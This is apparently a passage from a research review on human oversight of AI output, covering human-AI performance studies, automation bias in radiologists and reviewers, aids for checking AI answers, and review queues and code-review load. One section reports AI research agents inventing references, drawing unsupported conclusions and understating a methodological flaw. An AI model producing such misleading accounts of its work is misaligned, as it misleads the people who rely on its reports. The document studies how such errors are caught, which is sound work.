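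Using AI to review the research adds uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened 15,495 records, and GPT-6 Astra read the promising papers and extracted their numbers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then audited 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but call this a sanity check. Finding no such errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten, and AI models from different companies may misread a paper in the same way.

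The review includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably tested models that better ones have since replaced. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, so the 0.53 estimate may be too high. The corresponding test for synergy showed no significant sign of this pattern.

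### When the person is the weaker partner

The 2024 meta-analysis by the same researchers covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most work on generative AI. It found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23).

Vaccaro and colleagues split the results by whether people or the AI did better alone. People working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were stronger (average effect 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when the AI was stronger (average effect −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does.

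The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The participants who judged hotel reviews often trusted it at the wrong times. The AI judged 73 of every 100 reviews correctly, so a participant who always accepted its verdict would have scored 73%. The participants scored 69%, so for every 100 reviews they changed four more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. To match the AI, they would have had to correct wrong verdicts at 2.7 times the rate at which they overturned correct ones. If the AI had been right 98% of the time, they would have needed a ratio of 49. An employee who rewrites a refund reply has an easier task, since her replacement for a good draft may also be good.

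The loss in the earlier experiments has reappeared with generative AI, but the gain where people were stronger may not have. When people are better than the AI, comparing the combination with the better of the two is the same as comparing it with people alone. A gain like the one from 2024 should therefore show up in *AutoAnalysis* as a clear advantage over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues found a wide advantage only where the AI was stronger. The research teams in the table fit this pattern, since people did about as well without AI as with it.

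The results of the 2024 analysis also varied by type of task. There was a loss of 0.27 for decisions between fixed options and a gain of 0.19 for open-ended creation, such as writing a text or making an image. The gain was based on only 34 effect sizes, though, and could have been chance. Refund desk employees do both kinds of work, because they decide whether to approve a draft and sometimes write a new one.

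One fair objection to using these experiments today is their age. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the 2024 analysis's effect sizes come mostly from simpler systems, often ones that sort things into categories, and may not describe collaboration with current AI. *AutoAnalysis* partly answers this objection, because it draws on almost entirely different experiments, all with generative AI, and still finds an average loss.

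### Better models, same grades

If people with AI fall short of the AI alone, a better model might widen the gap. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested 13 language models in a preregistered randomised trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks from their own profession, such as evaluating vendor contracts or analysing test results, which took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of the models through a chatbot. Professionals with more than five years' experience graded the work from 0 to 7. After adjustment for profession and task, AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91.

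For the tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also had graders mark answers that the models had produced by themselves.

| | Model alone | Person with model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker models | about 3.3–3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | about 5.0–6.0 | about 4.3 |

People without AI averaged 3.52 on these tasks. The models' own grades rose by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The grades of people using the models did not rise (the estimate was −0.03). People improved on the weaker models' work, but those with the strongest models handed in much worse work than the models could produce alone.

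The data are precise enough to distinguish the two trends. The margin of error around the flat trend is about −0.33 to 0.27, which excludes the 0.51 for models alone. But the flat trend rests on 167 submissions, only about a dozen per model, so the trial provides little evidence about any one model. In another of Merali's calculations, grades do rise with the model's release date, but that calculation treats people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so it mixes the benefit of newer models with the benefit of having any model.

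Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard instead of getting the most from the AI tool, and that they can improve a draft only if it is not much better than their own work. When the draft is far better, their changes lower its quality towards that of their own work.

The pay gives some support to the idea of a fixed standard, because participants received $15 for any work graded 2 or above, even if it was mediocre. But they earned another $15 for a grade of 5 or more, and copying a strong model's complete answer would often have earned that bonus with less effort, so laziness doesn't explain the result well. More likely, many people couldn't tell how good the model's answer was, or never saw such an answer.

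Participants may never have seen a good draft, because they wrote their own requests to the chatbot. A participant might have asked for help with one paragraph and written the rest. The trial compares participants' submissions with separate answers from the models, not with the drafts participants received, so it doesn't directly show anyone making a good draft worse. The graders may also have been swayed by polish, which would favour answers that came straight from a model. Comparing each participant's chat with the final submission would help separate these explanations.

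The participants' task also differed from the refund employee's. They produced work with a chatbot's help, whereas she receives a finished draft that she can approve unchanged. Most participants came through an online research platform, and the models had little access to other software. The trial is a good reason to worry about staff who rewrite strong drafts, but it is weaker evidence about staff who only approve or reject them.

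### What people added in 280 research runs

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out social science research, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. People can stop the work at set points, called gates. In the main experiment, the system ran 200 times on four datasets, always with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model. Critical failures, such as invented references or conclusions that the data didn't support, occurred in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones.

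In the constrained version, the language model did only the reasoning, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method and the publication. The drop of 56 percentage points therefore measures the combined effect of all three changes. To separate the effects, Zhu and colleagues ran the system another 80 times on two of the datasets, switching the human approvals and the fixed code on and off. The failure rates were as follows.

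| | With human gates | Without human gates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Without fixed code | 45% | 70% |

The gates cut failures by 15 percentage points when the system had fixed code and by 25 when it didn't, an average of 20. The fixed code cut failures by 30 points on average, so it appears to have contributed more than the people did. But each failure rate comes from only 20 runs, so the drop from 35% to 20% with fixed code is a drop from seven failures to four. Over all 80 runs, there were 13 failures in 40 with gates and 21 in 40 without, which is compatible with anything from no benefit to a reduction of about 40 points.

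The researchers also counted a run as a success when a person refused to publish a flawed study. That is reasonable, since the gate is meant to stop bad work. But the unconstrained version had no way to withhold a study, so part of the improvement comes from releasing fewer studies rather than producing better ones.

The expert ratings give an idea of how large that part is. The experts judged that 35 of the 100 constrained runs in the main experiment lacked a credible way of showing cause and effect, but only 16 runs counted as failures. So at least 19 runs with an unsound method didn't count as failures, presumably because a person had stopped them.

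The paper doesn't report how many studies the gates withheld, which a firm that wants finished work would need to know. If the gates withheld 30 of the 100, for example, the 16 failures would be among 70 released studies, an error rate of 23%. The paper also doesn't report how many sound studies the gates withheld, or how long people spent on their decisions.

In one case, the system proposed to measure the effect of a Chinese rural health insurance scheme on inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. This works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began. The fixed code showed that they weren't, but early drafts understated the problem and included attempts to repair the analysis. After further rounds of review, the person at the final gate refused to publish the study, based on the evidence from the fixed code.

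The constraints helped most with a register of households from Qing-dynasty China, where failures fell from 88% to 16%. A search of the medical literature found only two papers on this dataset, compared with thousands on each of the other datasets. The model had probably seen little about it in training, so extra safeguards may help more on unfamiliar material. But the researchers didn't test gates separately on this dataset, so the improvement may have come from the fixed code.

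### Applying the averages to one review job

These averages are a reason for the homeware shop to doubt that its employee improves the AI's replies, but they don't show how much she improves or worsens them. The 2024 results suggest that her effect depends on whether she or the AI is better at the task. The shop can find that out only by grading the AI's unreviewed replies to its own customers alongside hers.

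The effect of human review also depends on what the employee may do with a draft, so a result about one role may not apply to another. Merali's participants wrote the final version themselves, while the people at the research gates could stop a study. If the employee approves good replies unchanged, she can't reduce their quality to that of her own work, though she can still reject one by mistake.

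An employee who checks an AI's replies could become better at it with experience than the people in the experiments were. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn. It found tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies that told people how their decisions had turned out. Studies that provided AI explanations tended to show positive synergy if they also gave this feedback, and negative synergy if they didn't. Other differences between the studies may explain these results. But if the employee hears which of the replies she approved led to complaints, she has a chance to learn when the AI is wrong.

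An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues note that even where AI is more accurate on average, people may be worth keeping if they prevent rare and very damaging errors. Suppose the employee makes 50 of every 1,000 replies slightly worse, but stops one that promises £8,000 instead of £80. The average quality falls, but the shop is still better off. Many of the experiments in the 2024 analysis measured only overall accuracy, and at least one used as few as 15 images. An experiment that small would almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in a thousand cases.

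## Why do reviewers miss AI errors, and what helps them?

An employee can stop a reply that promises £8,000 instead of £80 only if she notices the mistake. Researchers have given people wrong AI output to test how often they notice the errors.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. The employee makes an error of commission if she follows wrong advice, for instance by approving the promise of a refund in three days. She makes an error of omission if she fails to act because the AI didn't prompt her to. For example, she may never think to check the 30-day limit because the draft about the lamp doesn't mention it.

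*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known experiment on commission errors, in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to make the product look credible, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, the results show how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how often a real product would mislead its staff.

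Experience also helped in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a test with nine readers of brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear 63% of the time without the AI's marks and 23% of the time with them. Very experienced readers gave it 63% of the time either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

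### Starting from a finished draft

A reviewer who receives a finished draft tends to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short description. Some worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, in one of three formats. Radiologists adopted GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 25–31% of the time when it was the only one given, with little or no explanation, and 63–80% of the time when it was the top one in a list of five.

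Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about others. An employee comparing five draft replies could likewise fail to think of a better one.

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) measured how much people change a draft. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit research paper abstracts. Some received the original abstract, and others received one written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told about half of each group where their abstract came from. Editors could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted their version.

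| Draft | Source disclosed? | Average characters changed | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 74% |
| AI-written | No | 245 | 71% |
| AI-written | Yes | 211 | 77% |

Editors who didn't know the source changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI's abstracts than in human-written ones. They also found the AI's abstracts more readable, and the more readable an abstract seemed, the less they changed it. Editors with doctorates instead changed the AI's text more. Knowing that a draft came from an AI didn't make people edit it more heavily. They edited it less, and acceptance rose from 71% to 77%, but both differences could be due to chance.

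Lighter editing may have been the right response, since reviewers accepted the AI's abstracts about as often as the human ones. Hazra and colleagues didn't plant any errors, so their trial can't show whether editors missed any. It does suggest that people judge how much work a draft needs partly by how well it reads, which is a poor guide to an AI's accuracy. Fluent text might therefore worsen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tests this directly.

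### What prompts people to check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. An open question about checking received 890 usable answers. Of those respondents, three quarters said they check the output at least sometimes, but only 13% said they always do. A quarter described comparing it with other sources, for example by searching the web.

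Some survey respondents said they checked AI output because the topic was important or a mistake would embarrass them. One wrote, "Always as I am responsible for the results." Others said they didn't check because they trusted the AI, used it only for trivial things, or would lose the time they were trying to save. These accounts may be flattering, so the survey is better evidence of why people check than of how often they do.

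About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that this will miss errors that are hard to spot. An employee who doesn't know how long the bank takes has no reason to question "three working days".

Other respondents had checked at first and then stopped as they came to trust the AI. This is a natural response to a good record, but employees may then be paying the least attention when a rare error occurs. Margondai and colleagues cite vigilance research showing that the longer people monitor a system that rarely fails, the worse they get at it. They also describe a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua with recruiters who used AI to assess job applications. Recruiters with a better AI read the CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

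Most experiments on error detection make errors common so that there are enough to study. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, made 30% of the later suggestions wrong. If only 2% of the shop's drafts are bad, its employee may well catch a smaller share of them than participants in these experiments do. A backlog would make this worse by leaving her less time for each draft.

### When checking takes effort or expertise

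Reviewers also let errors through because correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A support desk creates the same problem if approving takes one click but correcting means filling in a form with six fields. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check independently.

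In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people who had neither the expertise nor the source material each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and people's first guesses were right 55% of the time. They then discussed each question with an OpenAI model from 2023, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The model answered three of the four questions correctly.

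On the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, people reached the right answer 72 times (38%). In 40 of those cases, they probed the model from different angles until it contradicted itself or gave them enough information to work out the answer. In another 20, the model supported the right answer when they asked. Access to other sources doesn't necessarily help. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

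### Rejecting correct output

The same people also rejected good answers. Overall they were right 71% of the time, so they ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right. In some of these cases, the model may have given a worse answer in conversation than it had given before the experiment. Anyone who had accepted all of the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

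Doctors show the same reluctance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists rejected up to a quarter of correct diagnoses, depending on the format, and GPT-4 alone did better than any of the groups.

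Lab results may not carry over to a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison can't distinguish doctors who used the chatbot critically from doctors who ignored it.

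### Three aids for checking an AI's answer

Software could help evaluators check AI output faster and miss fewer errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of providing this help with 162 American adults, 54 in each group. The participants judged whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three popular science articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as the study's location and main finding, and on average 30% were wrong. The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, and the false answer claimed a 35% rise in breeding success.

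One group had the whole article. Another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third had an explanation written by an AI, but not the article.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
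| Implied catch rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Implied false rejection rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the others if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Correct judgements are the good answers accepted plus the bad answers caught, and accepted answers are the good answers accepted plus the bad answers missed. Subtracting accepted answers from correct judgements therefore gives the bad answers caught minus the bad answers missed. For the group with AI explanations, this difference is −5.7 per 100 answers, so the group caught about 12 of the 30 bad answers and missed about 18.

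The difference in overall accuracy between the groups could have been due to chance, but the drop in error detection with AI explanations was far too large for that. People who saw the explanations also trusted the AI's answers more, and were as confident in their own judgements as people in the other two groups. People given the retrieved passages caught at least as many errors as those given the whole article, in less than three quarters of the time, but they rejected more good answers.

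The aids made no difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the whole article than with an AI explanation. They were also slightly more accurate with the whole article than with passages, although that difference could be chance. Passages may have helped less because three paragraphs can leave out some of what went into a summary.

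The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and professionals might be more careful. But Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who seemed not to have opened the aid, and in an office such people would still be reviewing. For the AI explanations, the researchers asked the AI to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The AI sometimes pointed out an error anyway, but one told to look for errors might have helped more.

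### How explanations can raise accuracy and hide errors

Spitzer and colleagues found that AI explanations helped radiologists. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a single diagnosis.

But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw none. The gain seems to have come mostly from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it didn't) and from radiologists being more willing to accept its correct diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues considered only cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage. They conclude that it helped radiologists judge whether the AI was correct. Their data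 support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a bare answer.

Explanations can therefore improve average accuracy without improving error detection, and even while harming it. When an AI is usually right, accepting its good answers matters more for average accuracy than catching its bad ones. If an AI were wrong 10% of the time, the catch rates and false rejection rates from Irons and colleagues would imply that people with the whole article judge 89% of answers correctly, and that 3.1% of the answers they release are wrong. People with AI explanations would judge 92% correctly, but 6.3% of the answers they released would be wrong. At the same catch and false rejection rates, explanations would give higher average accuracy than the whole article whenever the AI was wrong less than about 18% of the time.

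*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a similar result in pathology, where an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

The other information a reviewer can see also matters. The radiologists could compare the reasoning with the scans, but the people given explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment had nothing to compare them with. If the shop's software explains why a customer is owed £80, it should show the explanation next to the order record and the refund policy.

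### Changing how the reviewer works

Warning reviewers that the AI can make mistakes probably won't help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Kelley and colleagues' respondents disliked general warnings and preferred instructions to check the result, and some wanted to know how to check it.

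One way to resist anchoring is to decide on an answer before seeing the AI's. The employee could work out from the order record what the customer is owed, and only then open the draft. In *Confirmation bias*, everyone guessed first, but the average probability they assigned to the AI's answer still rose from 53% to 81% after they talked to it. A first guess is evidently not enough when it is little better than chance. No group skipped the guess, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have deferred even more without it.

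*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who reassessed their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's. Some changed a rating because the AI drew attention to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When the rating stayed the same and only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer should work best for reviewers who know the subject, but they have to do part of the work the AI was supposed to save, so the shop might reserve this for large refunds.

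*Confirmation bias* also tested whether seeing AI-written arguments for both possible answers helps reviewers. People who saw them were more accurate when the AI was wrong, but had no significant advantage overall. The benefit came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test.

A checklist can turn a vague instruction to review the reply into specific questions about the amount, the delivery date, the deadline and the payment time. This could help because participants in Irons and colleagues' study found single facts easier to judge than summaries. A checklist also guards against errors of omission, since it can include the 30-day limit even if the draft doesn't. It won't help with a fault that nobody thought to include.

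A second reader catches some of what the first one misses. If each reader misses 30% of bad drafts independently, both will miss only 9%. But some errors are harder for everyone, which makes a second reader less helpful. If each reader catches 90% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, each still misses 30% on average, but together they miss 13%. If either reader can reject a draft and each wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, together they reject up to 19% of good drafts. The second reader should not know the first one's verdict, or she may defer to her colleague as well as to the AI.

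The shop can't tell from these findings how well its own employee is doing. It can't rely on her confidence either, since the people who caught 40% of the errors felt as sure as those who caught 81%. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewer detects, though they don't test this themselves. The shop could slip 50 bad drafts into the queue over several weeks, with software that blocks any she approves. If she rejects 35, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56–81%. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, because she could catch obvious typos and still miss an outdated refund time.

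Planted errors could also help keep a reviewer alert by making mistakes less rare. They may be most useful when she is new to the job, because people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which taught them to trust the product just before it began making errors.

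## What happens when AI output grows faster than review capacity?

Even an employee who catches most errors can read only so many drafts in a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as an inequality in which the number of outputs needing review, multiplied by the time per review, can't exceed reviewers' available hours. If the shop's AI starts producing more drafts than its employee can check, the shop can let drafts wait, check each one less carefully, leave some checking to software, produce fewer drafts or pay for more reviewers.

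### A queue at the refund desk

Suppose drafts arrive at random times and the employee takes four minutes on average to check one, so she can check at most 15 an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to this kind of work. Let s be the average checking time, ρ the share of her time that checking takes up, and c² the variance of the checking times divided by the square of their average. Before she opens it, the average draft waits

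ρ/(1−ρ) · (1+c²)/2 · s

With c² = 1, which means that checking times vary quite widely, the waits are as follows.

| Drafts per hour | Share of her time | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 13.5 | 90% | 36 minutes |
| 14.25 | 95% | 76 minutes |
| 15 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing output from 12 drafts an hour to 14.25, a rise of less than a fifth, makes the wait for review nearly five times as long. If output doubles from 12 drafts an hour to 24, the backlog grows by nine drafts an hour and reaches 72 by the end of an eight-hour day.

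A second employee sharing the queue would bring the average wait down to about 7 minutes. Halving the checking time would bring it down to 8 minutes without a second salary, but more errors would get through. In the simplest version of Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If four minutes of checking catch 80% of bad drafts, two minutes catch about 55%. With twice as many drafts to check, she would then miss more than four times as many bad ones.

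The shop could instead let software release the routine half of the drafts. The reviewer would then have 12 an hour, as before, but the routine drafts are probably the quick ones. If they take three minutes each and the others take five, the 12 she still reviews fill the whole hour and the queue still grows.

Missed errors also come back as complaints and corrections. In an example with invented numbers, Bartolucci and Vivo suppose that a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, checking takes half an hour, but 15% of tasks come back later and need over two hours of extra work. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if a new task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 to 42 minutes, because other tasks have to wait behind the occasional long repair. When the team is much busier, the time saved matters more and AI shortens the wait.

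The model also explains why a conscientious reviewer might check less under pressure. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so as the queue grows, a draft has to look riskier before it is worth checking. This is theory, but *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence of something similar among patent examiners. When a promotion reduces the hours they get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

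### A software firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a rapid increase in output at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the product. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, as well as logs of who used AI tools and when.

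Developers who took up AI early were already more productive than others, so a simple comparison of users and non-users would exaggerate its effect. He and his colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. This is called a staggered difference-in-differences design because developers started at different times. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Before developers adopted AI, their output was flat relative to the comparison group's, which supports the assumption but can't prove it, since developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

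The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, mostly through gains that built up with use. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

The evidence on review is weaker, because it consists of company-wide trends with no comparison group. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The kind of review pull requests received also changed.

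| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, there were many more silent approvals even though their share stayed constant. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that reviewers commented on rose from 39 to about 65, the number they approved silently rose from 50 to about 145, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so it is only a rough sign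 of shallow review.

Queues also grew. Before the increase, 90% of pull requests with a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The time for all pull requests recovered sooner because fewer of them went through this kind of review. The company had tried every other option but had not reduced its output.

### Was the missing review dispensable?

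The company's measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general.

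Perhaps the company didn't need much of the human review it lost, since half of its pull requests had only ever been approved without comment. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves some changes without a person. A model estimates the risk of each change, an AI reviewer usually reads the code, and automatic checks must pass. The system had released more than 331,000 changes. Changes that went through it were reverted a third as often as other changes and led to production incidents, which are failures in the live product, a fiftieth as often.

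The system picks changes that look safe, so those changes should cause less trouble even if human review is valuable. The comparison is good evidence that Meta can identify safer changes, but it doesn't show what human review would have added. The software company's flat revert rate has a similar problem, because automated review expanded as human review shrank and may have caught the same errors. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) questions how much independent evidence is left when one model writes a change and another approves it.

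The other possibility is that reverts miss harms that take longer to appear. A developer reverts a change only after someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. A security flaw can sit in working code until an attacker finds it, and a company may not discover that nobody understands a piece of code until that code breaks. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss such costs. They also found that developers' bug fixes grew 2.6-fold with AI use, while all their pull requests grew 1.8-fold. This is a reason for caution but doesn't prove harm, because the additional fixes may be for old bugs and AI writes pull request titles that are easier to classify.

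Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, propose how such harm could build up. They used a language model to sort claims from blog posts and Reddit threads, then connected the claimed causes and effects by hand. In their theory, a heavy load makes reviews shallower, so reviewers understand less of the code and their next reviews get worse. The researchers haven't tested this, and their data on open-source projects show that oversight can recover. The share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about the 14% rate for human-written ones by early 2026.

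A company could test which explanation is right by randomly assigning similar changes to automated review alone or to automated review plus a person, and following both groups for a year. If the human review was unnecessary, incidents and security flaws should be about equally common in both groups. If reverts miss slow harms, the revert rates might match while other faults become more common in the group without human review. The company would have to trace each fault to the change that caused it, which wasn't possible with He and colleagues' data.

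Serious incidents are rare, so even a large trial could miss a difference. If one reviewed change in 1,000 causes an incident and skipping human review doubles the risk, a trial with 10,000 changes in each group would produce about 10 incidents with review and 20 without, a difference that could still be due to chance. Security specialists could also inspect a random sample from both groups without knowing which changes a person had reviewed. To test whether skipping review leaves engineers with a poorer understanding of the code, the company could time them as they diagnose faults planted in code from each group.

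### How reviewers experience the extra load

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. They used 2,590 responses, from 9% of those contacted, and people frustrated with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. Only respondents who had also worked before AI tools arrived were asked what had changed since.

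| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | Yes | The opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews are less thorough than the reviewer wanted more often | 47% | 19% |
| Reviewing is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |

However, respondents were less likely than before to find that a pull request's description lacked the context they needed, and they reported no overall change in how often evidence of testing was missing.

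Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing. Among those asked how they used it, 79% used it to understand a change, and 46% had it draft comments and then chose which to post. Only 13% used it to decide which pull requests to look at first. Most thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

People who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't. The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, but the result is still evidence against the idea that AI review solves the volume problem. Reviewers also have to check the AI's comments, and 54% said the AI missed important issues at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was inadequate.

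Similar complaints come from outside software. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang draw on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations to describe the review of reports, proposals and presentations. They say the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but with AI the writer does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. Even a writer with no expertise in the subject can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15–30 minutes, but an expert needs hours to correct it.

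Reviewers become overloaded because there are more reports to check, which the reversed percentages alone don't show. If a report once took eight hours to write and two to check, cutting the writing to half an hour raises review's share of the total time to 80%, but the review still takes two hours. However, someone who writes a report every half hour produces 16 in an eight-hour day, and checking those takes 32 hours. Reports that need more correction than before take even longer.

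Tate and Yang report that experts sometimes approve work because they can't keep up with the volume, and that some burn out and leave. The organisation may replace them with junior staff who trust the AI more and approve its work faster. The queue would then shrink as quality fell, and a manager who measured only waiting times would think the review process had improved. Tate and Yang give no figures on how common this is.

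### Moving checks upstream

A reviewer can specify in advance what a good output must look like and have software test for it, instead of inspecting every finished output. At the refund desk, she could write a rule that no reply may promise a card refund in less than five working days, and a program could check every draft against it. If writing and testing the rule takes ten hours and saves one of her four minutes per draft, she recovers that time after 600 drafts, or about three working days at 24 drafts an hour.

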